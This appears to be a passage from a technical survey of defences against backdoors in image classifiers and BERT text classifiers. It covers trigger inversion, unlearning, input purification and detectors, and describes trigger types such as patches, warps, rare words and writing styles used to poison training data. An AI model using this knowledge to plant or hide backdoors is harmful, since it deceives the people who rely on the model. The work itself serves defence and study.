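FeatureRE and UNICORN search for the backdoor directly, one candidate class at a time. Xu and colleagues object that the defender has clean images but knows nothing about the triggered ones. Their method, BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features), therefore starts with the features the model needs to classify clean images. It treats the remaining features as suspect and trains a single UNet to change them.

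### Separating the benign features

Like FeatureRE, BTI-DBF splits the classifier into A and B at the last convolutional layer. It looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, that minimises

L(B(m·A(x)), y) − L(B((1 − m)·A(x)), y)

summed over the clean images x and their correct labels y. The first term is low when the marked features are enough to classify the image correctly. The minus sign means that the search also tries to make the model wrong when B receives only the unmarked features.

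In the five-feature example, a clean dog image has the features (2, 0, 1, 0.1, 0), and the trigger sets the last two to 6 and 4. With the mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the first term gives B the features (2, 0, 1, 0, 0), which B still classifies as "dog". The second term gives B the features (0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0), which B can classify no better than chance. This mask separates the trigger's features from the others, and the defender can test it without a triggered image.

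FeatureRE lets its mask cover at most 5 per cent of the features, whereas BTI-DBF sets no limit and determines how many are benign through its search. Fractional mask values also allow a feature to be partly benign and partly suspect. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues describe two remaining assumptions, that the backdoor's features are separable from the benign ones and that the trigger changes the image only slightly.

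### Training the generator

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a UNet G that turns a clean image into a triggered one. G minimises

‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖

subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

The generated image should have almost the same benign features as the original and very different suspect ones. If G changes the dog's features to (2.1, 0, 1, 5, 3), the benign features move by 0.1 and the suspect ones by about 5.7, for a score of −5.6. Whenever a generated image is farther from the original than the limit τ, the training step only reduces that distance and does not use the features.

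Xu and colleagues set the limit τ to 0.3 and suggest the Euclidean distance, but they probably average it over the pixels in some way. Without averaging, a two-by-two patch that changes each colour value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a distance of 1.7, so a limit of 0.3 would exclude their own patch trigger.

The generator's loss does not require the model to misclassify anything. This loss works as a trigger search only if the backdoor uses the suspect features that a small change can move furthest. This is plausible, because the attacker has trained the model to react strongly to a small change. The generator may also move the features differently in each image, which suits input-aware triggers better than FeatureRE's single average pattern does.

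BTI-DBF needs no class scan because both of its formulas use only each image's correct label. The defender trains one generator, however many classes the model has, then runs the generated images through the model and takes the most frequent prediction as the target class. Xu and colleagues report a training time of about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's. However, their released code includes a separate pre-training script that is not in the paper's algorithms, so the total time may be longer.

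The method also used more data than competing methods usually do. The main tests used 5 per cent of the training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10, while UNICORN uses 100. Xu and colleagues still describe the results with 1 per cent as promising.

BTI-DBF is more sensitive to the choice of layer than FeatureRE. Using the 15th layer of ResNet18 instead of the last convolutional layer reduced the share of trials in which BTI-DBF found the true target class from 100 to 16 per cent for input-aware triggers and from 98 to 44 per cent for quantisation. The same change reduced FeatureRE's accuracy on input-aware triggers by only five percentage points.

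### Unlearning the backdoor

Xu and colleagues designed BTI-DBF for people who want to use a suspicious model safely, so their paper concentrates on repairing the model and cleaning its inputs. To repair the model, they retrain its weights to minimise

L(f(x), y) + L(f(G(x)), y) + ‖A(x) − A(G(x))‖

The generated images keep their correct labels, so the model f learns to ignore whatever G adds. The last term moves the features of each generated image back towards those of the original.

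Retraining once may leave other triggers working, as Qiao and colleagues found when they retrained a model against a single recovered patch. BTI-DBF therefore runs five rounds of retraining. Before each round after the first, it finds a new mask for the repaired model and trains the generator again.

### Purifying the inputs

A defender who cannot or does not want to change the model can train a second UNet, R, to undo what G does. Every input then passes through R before it reaches the model. R minimises the sum of two losses:

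L(f(R(G(x))), y) + ‖A(x) − A(R(G(x)))‖ + ‖x − R(G(x))‖

L(f(R(x)), y) + ‖A(x) − A(R(x))‖ + ‖x − R(x)‖

The first loss trains R to turn a triggered picture back into the original, matching its label, features and pixels. The second trains R to leave clean pictures unchanged. Without this second loss, clean accuracy fell sharply on a model with a patch backdoor.

This defence also runs for five rounds. After the first round, G trains against the features of R(G(x)) instead of G(x), so it searches for triggers that survive purification. The defender can also use R to catch an attack in progress by flagging any input whose predicted class changes after purification. On CIFAR-10, this caught 88.5 to 99.0 per cent of triggered images, depending on the attack.

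Xu and colleagues tested both defences on ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, traffic signs in 43 classes and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks used a patch, a blend with random noise, WaNet's warp, input-aware patterns and quantisation, plus a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The averages over these attacks are:

| Dataset | Measure | No defence | Unlearning | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
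| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 93.8% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 97.5% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| Traffic signs | ASR | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet subset | Clean accuracy | 71.4% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| ImageNet subset | ASR | 99.9% | 6.1% | 5.0% |

The ASR did not exceed 10 per cent in any single result. Purification reduces accuracy more because R slightly alters every clean picture too. Both defences also worked against all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, where the highest remaining ASR was 5.72 per cent, and on ImageNet models with all 1,000 classes, where it was below 5 per cent.

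FeatureRE's repair did better than unlearning on some attacks and much worse on others. On CIFAR-10 it left an ASR of 0.02 per cent for the warp, with less loss of clean accuracy, but about 35 per cent for the patch and 100 per cent for quantisation. The retraining method I-BAU was more competitive. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 3.3 per cent, and on traffic signs it slightly outperformed unlearning on both ASR and clean accuracy. But on the ImageNet subset, I-BAU left four of the five backdoors with an ASR above 95 per cent, so that dataset is the main evidence for preferring BTI-DBF to I-BAU.

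### What the mask and the repeated rounds contribute

Xu and colleagues removed the feature mask by setting it to zero, which tells the generator to change all the features as much as possible. The share of trials in which it found the true target class fell from between 98 and 100 per cent to between 22 and 68 per cent. Unlearning suffered as well, and it also did worse without the repeated rounds. The table gives the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10:

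| Trigger | Full method | Without repeated rounds | Without the feature mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.36% | 21.54% | 35.08% |
| Blend | 7.92% | 31.79% | 18.58% |
| Warp | 0.94% | 10.51% | 28.39% |
| Input-aware | 1.22% | 6.84% | 33.87% |
| Quantisation | 5.02% | 42.31% | 84.44% |

For quantisation, the generator found the right target class in 98 per cent of trials, but unlearning without repeated rounds left an ASR of 42.31 per cent. A generator can therefore identify the right class without covering everything that sets off the backdoor. Purification depended less than unlearning on the mask and repeated rounds, though its ASR still rose to 21.66 per cent for the patch without the mask and to 21.18 per cent for input-aware triggers without repeated rounds.

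### BTI-DBF as a model detector

Finding the target class of a backdoored model is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The trials above included no clean models, so they give no false-alarm rate, and one reviewer complained that the paper showed no detection performance. Later researchers still used BTI-DBF as a detector. *BAN*, which presents a rival detector, tested it on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 models with each of five types of backdoor. BTI-DBF raised no false alarms and caught nearly all the input-aware and quantisation backdoors, but it missed most of the patch and warping backdoors and all of the blended ones.

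*BAN* attributes these failures to the search for the mask. It argues that the search can lower the total by marking every feature as benign, because the second term of the formula has a minus sign. That term then receives only zeros and drops out. If this happened, the generator would have no suspect features to change and would do best by returning each image unchanged.

The proposed fix, BTI-DBF*, adds a penalty λ·|m| on the size of the mask, with λ = 0.75. This table compares how many models each version flagged. The last two columns describe the mask found without the penalty in a model of each kind, and the score is the value of the original formula.

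| Trigger | BTI-DBF, flagged of 20 | BTI-DBF*, flagged of 20 | Share of features marked benign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Patch | 5 | 18 | 98.3% | −2.03 |
| Blend | 0 | 20 | 99.1% | −2.18 |
| Warp | 7 | 18 | 94.0% | −2.34 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 20 | 96.4% | −2.22 |
| Quantisation | 20 | 20 | 88.6% | −2.69 |

### Does the formula force the mask to all ones?

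A short calculation, which neither paper makes, suggests that it does not, because the loss on the unmarked features stays above zero even when they are all set to zero. If B receives only zeros and its biases are close to zero, it gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the loss is about ln 10, or 2.30. An all-ones mask on an accurate model therefore scores about −2.30.

Other masks can score lower than the all-ones mask. If the unmarked features give the correct class a probability of 1 per cent, their loss is 4.61, and the total is about −4.6 as long as the marked features still classify the images correctly. When a model has such a mask but the search ends at all ones, the search has missed a better solution that the formula allows.

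The measurements in *BAN* fit this account. The quantisation mask scored −2.69, well below −2.30, and left 11 per cent of the features unmarked. The patch and blend masks marked nearly all of them and scored above −2.30. In the patch model, the few unmarked features still pointed slightly towards the correct class, with a loss of 2.17.

Patches may be difficult because the features they activate are close to zero on clean images. In the five-feature example, the unmarked features of a clean dog are (0.1, 0), so B's prediction from them is essentially a guess. The correct mask therefore scores barely better than all ones, which leaves the search with little to guide it. BTI-DBF's main advantage is that it needs only clean images, but this limits it when those images reveal almost nothing about the backdoor.

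A mask can mark nearly all features as benign and still work, since a backdoor may need few features. The input-aware mask marked 96.4 per cent of the features as benign, more than the warp mask did, yet BTI-DBF detected 19 of the 20 input-aware models and only seven of the warp models. The remaining 3.6 per cent is about 300 features, close to the 410 that FeatureRE allows for the whole backdoor.

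The penalty clearly improves detection, but perhaps not by finding the benign features. For the patch, the penalised mask marked 28 per cent of the features, yet the other 72 per cent also classified clean images well, with a loss of only 0.26. By the original formula this mask scores −0.05, far worse than the nearly full mask. The penalty may help simply because it leaves the generator more features to change. The ablation by Xu and colleagues also suggests this, since a generator with no mask still found the patch's target class in 68 per cent of trials.

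The penalty strength, λ, also needs careful tuning. In one CIFAR-10 model with 8,192 features, the mask values added up to 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. At 0.9, the marked features could no longer classify the images. *BAN* chooses λ based on the size of the mask, which a defender can measure without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. The benefit was uneven on models with 200 classes. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the penalty raised the number of warp backdoors caught from four to six out of ten but lowered the number of input-aware ones from nine to eight.

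*BAN* also retested unlearning on CIFAR-10. Afterwards, the ASR was below 5 per cent for warp, input-aware and quantisation backdoors, but 13.12 per cent for the patch and 100 per cent for the blend. Ordinary retraining on clean images left the blend's ASR at 99.99 per cent. A generator that returned its input unchanged could explain the similar results for the blend, because unlearning would then amount to ordinary retraining. However, Xu and colleagues had reduced the ASR of a weaker blend, also of random noise, to 7.92 per cent.

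Unlearning could also sharply reduce clean accuracy on larger datasets. On a Tiny-ImageNet model with a warp backdoor, accuracy fell from 58.32 to 39.49 per cent. Ordinary retraining left it at 51.53 per cent and removed the backdoor almost as well.

### The objection to purifying with recovered triggers

*REFINE* raises a more general objection to purification. Trigger inversion often finds "pseudo-triggers", changes unrelated to the attack that fool the model because it is vulnerable to small perturbations. A network trained to undo these changes may damage an image's ordinary content and leave the real trigger in place. The defender would not notice that the trigger remains, because checking requires images that contain it.

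The retests in *REFINE* support this for some attacks. The table sets the ASR that remained after purification beside the original results:

| Dataset and trigger | Xu and colleagues | *REFINE* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1.23% | 5.60% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 1.00% | 61.52% |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 1.60% | 4.37% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 1.11% | 88.92% |
| ImageNet subset, patch | 7.90% | 6.17% |
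| ImageNet subset, blend | 1.41% | 97.67% |
| ImageNet subset, warp | 0.14% | 92.17% |

Part of the difference may come from the triggers. Xu and colleagues blended in random noise, whereas *REFINE* blended in a Hello Kitty picture, whose edges and coloured areas may activate some of the same features as ordinary photographs. The triggers cannot explain the difference for the warp, because both papers used WaNet's default settings, though their ImageNet subsets differed. Unfamiliarity with BTI-DBF is also unlikely to explain it, because three of the method's five developers also worked on *REFINE*. In the retests, purification did work against a rotation of the whole image, a trigger that none of the earlier experiments had included, and left an ASR of 4.80 per cent on CIFAR-10.

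Results for patterns that cover the whole image also conflict. Xu and colleagues cut the ASR of a chessboard pattern to 2.07 per cent by purification and to zero by unlearning. But *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a new attack, reports that BTI-DBF's generator failed to recover a dense trigger of this kind.

*REFINE* offers an alternative that avoids trigger inversion. It trains a UNet to redraw every input so that the model classifies it according to a secret shuffling of the labels, then reverses the shuffle. Because the redrawn image doesn't have to keep its original features, the UNet can alter it enough to destroy an unknown trigger. With this defence, ASR was below 3 per cent for all seven attacks on both datasets. However, setup on CIFAR-10 took 37 minutes, compared with 15 for BTI-DBF's purification, and the defence needs far more clean images, although they can be unlabelled.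 Against a patch backdoor, its clean accuracy was 91.20 per cent with the full set of CIFAR-10 images and 83.93 per cent with a fifth of them, still four times the share that Xu and colleagues used.

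## Pretrained generative models as the source of triggers

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF train new UNets for each suspect model and need constraints to stop the UNets from making changes that would fool any classifier. A generator pretrained on millions of images or texts has a built-in constraint, because it produces some outputs far more readily than others. The defender can keep its weights fixed and use the suspect model to steer it. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi et al., 2025) steers a diffusion model for images, and *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) steers a large language model for text.

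### How the suspect classifier guides a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to real images in many small steps. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. A classifier can steer this process if each step also changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class.

DISTIL uses the suspect classifier for this. Its default generator is GLIDE, an OpenAI model trained on about 64 million images, which it runs for 50 steps. For a source class s and a target class t, DISTIL draws the next image from a normal distribution with the mean

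μ(x) + Σ·∇log(f(t|x) / f(s|x)) + λ·η

Here x is the current noisy image, μ(x) is the diffusion model's own estimate of the next one, Σ is the variance at that step, and f(t|x) is the probability the classifier gives class t. The gradient ∇ is the change to the pixels that most quickly raises the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the source's. If the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.1 and the source 0.4, the logarithm is −1.39. A change that makes both probabilities 0.2 raises it to 0.

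The last term, η, is random noise between 0 and 1, which DISTIL adds to regularise the search. Ordinary adversarial changes tend to depend on exact pixel values, so the noise disrupts them. A pattern the model has learned as a trigger should survive. In DISTIL's pseudo-code, the noise is strongest at the start and fades as the picture forms.

DISTIL keeps the finished picture as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives it a target-class probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise it starts again from new noise, up to five times.

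### From a candidate to a verdict

A picture that the classifier assigns to the target class need not be a trigger, so DISTIL tests whether it also works on other images. It adds the candidate δ to held-out images x of the source class and averages

f(t|x + δ) − f(s|x + δ)

Suppose the candidate trigger is added to two cat pictures, and the model then gives the target class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and "cat" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15. The differences are 0.85 and 0.55, so the score is their average, 0.70. DISTIL takes the highest score over all pairs of classes and flags the model if it exceeds a threshold. Mirzaei and colleagues expect backdoored models to score higher because training tied one pattern very strongly to one class.

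The generator can draw almost anything, but the test adds the same picture to every image, so DISTIL's triggers are fixed additions, like DeepInspect's.

### How much DISTIL does without clean images

The UNets in earlier detectors need clean images to transform. DISTIL can generate candidate triggers without any, because the diffusion model has already learned what images look like and the classifier's gradient is computed only on the image being generated.

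Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free, but the score uses held-out images from the source class. A faster version, which tries only one source class for each target, also appears to need images. It picks the source whose average internal features are least similar to the target's, and computing those averages ordinarily takes examples of every class. A defender with no images could therefore obtain candidate triggers but not score them as described. Images from another generator might be used instead. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) uses a GAN to synthesise images from the suspect model, so that the retraining method I-BAU can repair the model without clean data.

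A defender who only wants to know whether a model is backdoored may not need a generator. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random numbers directly into the classifier's final layers. They argue that planting a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the target class's region of feature space, so random features land there unusually often. Their detector, HTell, identified 99.03 per cent of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of 426 clean ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per model. In their tests on a smaller set of models, *FreeEagle* (2023), an earlier detector that needs no images, identified 35 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 12.5 per cent of clean ones. However, HTell does not recover the trigger, and they used 485 backdoored and 85 clean example models to set its thresholds.

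### Results on classifiers and object detectors

Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL with 11 other detectors on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They used 11 attacks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. DISTIL's average accuracy was 88.5 per cent, 7.1 percentage points above BTI-DBF, the best of the others. This gain is an average, although the paper describes it as "up to" 7.1 per cent. The gain was 14.0 points for input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10.

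The table averages the reported accuracies over the three datasets for seven of the attacks:

| Trigger | DISTIL | BTI-DBF | UNICORN | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Input-aware | 91.6% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| Blend | 91.3% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 60.7% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 91.0% | 79.7% | 64.8% | 52.9% |
| Sample-specific (ISSBA) | 86.6% | 72.4% | 73.3% | 61.6% |
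| Quantisation | 86.4% | 81.4% | 73.1% | 63.0% |
| Warp | 84.0% | 85.2% | 64.2% | 57.8% |

BackdoorBench has only one clean model per architecture, so Mirzaei and colleagues added 100 clean models from elsewhere. If those models were trained differently from the backdoored ones, a detector could be relying partly on that difference to tell them apart.

They also tested on six rounds of TrojAI, the US government competition. K-Arm, the detector whose scheduler FeatureRE borrows, did better than DISTIL in three of the four earliest rounds, with 91.3 against 83.1 per cent in the first. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this to most TrojAI triggers being patches. In the last round, DISTIL scored 80.4 per cent and K-Arm 61.7. That round has up to 130 classes, triggers that work only in certain places or colours, and decoy triggers in clean models. The main paper calls these figures accuracy, but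 the supplement to *DISTIL* labels the same six numbers as the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, and it requires no threshold.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture. For these models, DISTIL adds a second gradient that pulls the boxes towards a random corner, and it includes the boxes' movement in the score. Its accuracy was 63.7 per cent, 9.4 points above the next-best method but not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.951 in the same TrojAI round for ODSCAN, which searches only for polygon-shaped patches. The two measures differ, but the gap is large. Patches are the usual trigger for object detectors because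 an attacker can stick one on a real object, so ODSCAN loses little by making the narrower assumption.

DISTIL's triggers also helped repair models. Retraining CIFAR-10 models on them left an average ASR of 8.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for BTI-DBF's triggers. Mirzaei and colleagues used only the triggers from each rival method, so BTI-DBF ran without its repeated rounds. For quantisation, DISTIL's triggers reduced the ASR to 9.0 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for UNICORN's.

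### What the diffusion model contributes, and what it costs

The ablations changed one or more parts of DISTIL at a time. These are averages over the six TrojAI rounds:

| Version | Average result |
|---|---|
| DISTIL with clean images to guide generation | 83.7% |
| DISTIL | 81.5% |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 79.7% |
| No added noise | 78.6% |
| Faster version with one source class per target | 77.5% |
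| Diffusion model trained on LSUN | 76.5% |
| Fixed settings instead of tuned ones | 75.9% |
| Search over pixels, with clean images and no diffusion model | 65.9% |

The diffusion model matters most. Replacing it with a direct search over pixels lowered the average by more than 15 points, even though that search had clean images. A diffusion model trained on LSUN, which contains mostly pictures of rooms, buildings and a few kinds of object, still did much better than the pixel search, so the choice of diffusion model matters less. This suggests that DISTIL benefits more from a general bias towards coherent images than from training data that resembles the attacker's trigger. But the TrojAI rounds contain only polygon and filter triggers, so these ablations do not cover warps or quantisation.

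Checking every pair of classes is slow. On one RTX A5000 graphics card, DISTIL took about four minutes per model in the first two rounds and 14.4 hours in the last, where a model with 130 classes has 16,770 pairs. The faster version cut that to 12 minutes. Its results were 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than the full version's in every round, although Mirzaei and colleagues write that it keeps the same detection power.

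### A language model that rewrites text

Trigger inversion is harder for text because a search cannot change a word by a tiny amount. Reese and colleagues address this by searching over weighted mixtures of words and gradually forcing all the weight onto one word in each position. Using the recovered triggers for repair cut the ASR from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. However, the method searches for particular words, and an attacker can also use a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger.

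BadLLM-TG handles these by having a language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rewrite whole texts. The defender is in a different position from the one in earlier sections, because they have the poisoned training set but do not know which texts are poisoned. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the full set and record how much its confidence in each text varies early in training. Poisoned texts tend to vary most, so the commonest label among the top 5 per cent becomes the suspected target.
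2. Show Llama the texts with that label and ask it for patterns that might be the trigger.
3. Have Llama insert the suspected pattern into texts with other labels.
4. Run the classifier on the rewritten texts and give the results to Llama, which revises the prompt. Repeat from step 3.

Only the prompt changes, and Llama's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the reward. As printed, their formula maximises the loss for the target label, which would reward failed triggers, so it is probably missing a minus sign.

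In the example, the attacker used the word "cf" as a trigger in film reviews, and Llama identified it as an odd abbreviation in the first round. The classifier's raw scores for the two labels were 2.5 and −2.9 on a review without the trigger. When Llama added "cf" to the front of the review, the scores became −2.7 and 3.0, which flipped the predicted label. The exchange used 3,607 tokens. This is an easy case, partly because "cf" is a common trigger in backdoor research and may have appeared in Llama's training data.

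To repair the classifier, the defender has Llama add the recovered trigger to a copy of every training text, keeps the labels, and retrains on both sets. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT, a smaller language model, with film reviews, hate speech and news articles. The attacker had poisoned 20 per cent of each training set. The table gives the average ASR over the three datasets, with MuScleLoRA, the best of the four rival defences, for comparison:

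| Trigger | No defence | BadLLM-TG | MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Short sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% | 48.8% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% | 19.5% |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% | 42.9% |

Overall, BadLLM-TG reduced the attack success rate from 93.3 to 14.3 per cent, compared with 28.0 per cent for MuScleLoRA. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9 to 88.6 per cent, but it fell from 90.6 to 70.3 per cent on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger.

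The repeated rounds matter most for the less obvious triggers. Without them, the method left an ASR on the hate-speech data of 38.9 per cent for the rare word, 61.6 for the style, 97.2 for the sentence structure and 100 for the short sentence. Llama can partly detect a rare word from the data alone, but it needs the classifier's feedback to identify the others.

Zhang and colleagues use BadLLM-TG only to repair models. It would need changes to detect whether a model has a backdoor, because its first step always outputs a target label, even if the training set is clean. The experiments include no clean training set.

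### What a pretrained generator readily produces

A search with a pretrained generator relies on the generator readily producing something that sets off the backdoor. But the generator also readily produces real examples of the target class, which can change a clean model's answer. Llama could make any sentiment classifier switch to "positive" by rewriting "a dull film" as "a delightful film", and the reward does not penalise a change of meaning. Likewise, a clean classifier could steer a diffusion model towards an image of an ordinary airplane.

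DISTIL has no term to prevent this. Its patterns for clean TrojAI models look like noise, which is reassuring, but those models mostly classify artificial traffic signs, which GLIDE may not draw easily. Mirzaei and colleagues do not show the patterns for clean CIFAR-10 models, whose classes are everyday animals and vehicles. Two entries in the contest described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) did penalize triggers that resemble the target class.

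That contest built on a test by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier. The triggers were four patches, four natural objects such as a fork, and four styles such as jaguar fur. For each method, they showed 100 people its reconstructions and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. Methods that steered or fine-tuned an existing image generator were among the best, though no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. None of the methods recovered the styles, and neither did the 2024 entries, although one that fine-tuned a generator set a new record overall. The generator-based methods may have missed the styles because they made patches to paste into an image, and a patch cannot restyle the whole picture, however capable the generator.

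Warps and quantisation pose a similar problem for DISTIL. GLIDE could probably produce a slightly warped photograph, but adding it to another picture would not warp that picture. A fixed addition cannot round values to the nearest level either. Even if every value in the generated picture is a multiple of 8, adding 16 to a pixel of 173 gives 189, which is not a multiple of 8. A diffusion model has also learned to remove fine, random-looking detail, which helps DISTIL avoid adversarial noise but steers the search away from dithering and other faint patterns that an attacker might use.

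DISTIL nevertheless scored 84.0 per cent on warps and 86.4 per cent on quantisation, probably because it found other pictures that set off the same backdoors. On traffic signs, it named the true target class for 75 per cent of the warp models and 65 per cent of the quantisation models, whereas guessing among the 43 classes would be right about 2 per cent of the time. These substitutes are probably not small patches, because Neural Cleanse, which favours small masks, did little better than chance on the warp models. Nguyen and Tran trained the model to ignore such substitutes by adding random noise to the warp, but Mirzaei and colleagues did not test an attacker who does this.

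## Mechanism-agnostic detection without a trained generator

Several detectors need neither a trained generator nor assumptions about how the attacker made the trigger. CEPA, by Li and colleagues, reconstructs triggers by adjusting the pixels of each image directly. MM-BD and BAN look for traces of the backdoor in the model's scores or weights, without reconstructing a trigger.

### CEPA: a separate change for each image

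Like FeatureRE, CEPA lets the trigger change each image differently. It looks for a separate change δₓ for each clean image x and requires all the changes to shift the internal features in the same way. For a candidate target class t, it minimises the average over the clean images of

−log p(t | x + δₓ) + λ·‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

Here p(t | x + δₓ) is the probability that the model assigns to class t, f computes the features at some hidden layer, and μ is the common shift. The first term is low when the model classifies the changed image as the target class, and the second is low when the image's features have moved by about μ.

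The search alternates between two steps. With μ fixed, it adjusts each δₓ by gradient descent and clips the pixels to their valid range. With the changes fixed, the best μ is the average shift, because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances:

μ = mean(f(x + δₓ) − f(x))

CEPA has no explicit penalty on the size of the changes. The changes start at zero, and the search ends when more than 90 per cent of the images reach the target class and the average change has not shrunk for 50 steps. The weight λ is multiplied by 1.5 when the success rate stays above 90 per cent for five steps, and divided by 1.5 when the rate stays below.

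Each class then gets the score σ/‖μ‖, where σ is the root-mean-square distance of the individual shifts from μ. A backdoor should make this score small because the individual shifts are similar and the model's overfitting to the trigger makes the common shift large.

In the five-feature example, suppose the changes shift a dog's features by (0, 0, 0, 5.9, 4.0) and a lorry's by (0.2, 0, 0, 5.6, 4.2). The common shift is their average, (0.1, 0, 0, 5.75, 4.1), and its size is 7.06. Each shift lies 0.21 from it, so the ratio is 0.03. For a clean class, the shifts might be (−2, 0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, −3, 1, 0, 2), because each image is misclassified through different feature changes. The common shift then has size 2.87, each shift lies 2.29 from it, and the ratio is 0.80.

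FeatureRE models the trigger as setting certain features to fixed values, whereas CEPA models it as adding fixed amounts to them. Li and colleagues chose addition because later layers mostly compute weighted sums of the features.

They tested CEPA on ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, using one model for each of four attacks and one clean model. These are the MAD scores, for which the usual threshold is 2:

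| Layer and measure | Patch | Warp | Chessboard | Blend | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, size of the shift | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, size of the shift | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| Layer 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, both measures separate the four backdoored models from the clean one, the size of the shift by a wide margin. At layer 13, CEPA misses the chessboard backdoor, and the ratio gives the clean model a borderline score of 2.02. Li and colleagues suggest running CEPA on several layers with both measures and reporting a backdoor if any score reaches 2, but that rule would flag the only clean CIFAR-10 model in the test. Each additional score gives a clean model another chance to cross the threshold, so the threshold would have to rise with the number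 of scores.

The choice of layer also mattered on the CIFAR-100 dataset. For a VGG-16 model with a patch backdoor, the score for the size of the shift was 28.44 at layer 5 and 0.52 at layer 10. Li and colleagues explain that the ordinary signal for the target class dominates near the output. There, any change that reaches a class probably causes a similar shift, even in a clean model. FeatureRE, by contrast, worked best at the last convolutional layer.

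CEPA can also produce triggers for new images. It takes the common shift μ from the first search and looks for a change to the new image that moves its features by μ. The table compares the resulting ASRs:

| Trigger | Attacker's trigger | Changes found in the first search | Changes for new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.7% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Warp | 97.3% | 96.7% | 81.1% |
| Chessboard | 96.9% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
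| Blend | 91.5% | 93.3% | 88.9% |

The common shift therefore captures most of what sets off the backdoor, though less for the warp than for the other triggers. For the patch, the recovered change looked different from the attacker's but was in the same place.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the changes resembled each other as pixel patterns. Pixel similarity did not single out the target class for either the patch or the chessboard, even though the attacker had added the same chessboard to every image. This result supports looking for agreement in the internal features, whereas GangSweep looks for it in the pixels.

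### MM-BD: one class with too large a margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, detect a backdoor by how confident the model can become in each class. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. For each class c, MM-BD searches for the input with the largest margin:

r(c) = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c(x) is the logit of class c, and x can be any array of valid pixel values, even one that doesn't look like a picture. The search runs gradient ascent from random noise 30 times and keeps the best result. It requires no clean images and no assumptions about how the trigger gets into an image.

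The method relies on the model overfitting to the trigger. Photographs of birds vary a great deal, but every poisoned image contains the same trigger or a similar one. Training on this repeated pattern should raise the target class's logit and lower the others, giving the target class an unusually large maximum margin.

Wang and colleagues support this with a calculation for a linear model that classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. The model scores a clean image of the source class at least τ higher for that class than for the target class. With the trigger added, it scores the image at least τ higher for the target, so the trigger must shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. But replacing a clean image of one class with a clean image of another also shifts the difference between their scores by at least 2τ, so the calculation does not distinguish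 backdoored classes from clean ones. The case for MM-BD therefore depends on the overfitting argument and the experiments.

To decide whether the largest margin, r_max, is abnormal, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution H₀ to the margins of the other classes and computes

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of many values tends to be high by chance. With ten classes, a margin above 99 per cent of the fitted distribution gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹, or 0.086, which does not count as a backdoor at the usual threshold of 0.05. A margin above 99.9 per cent gives 0.009, which does.

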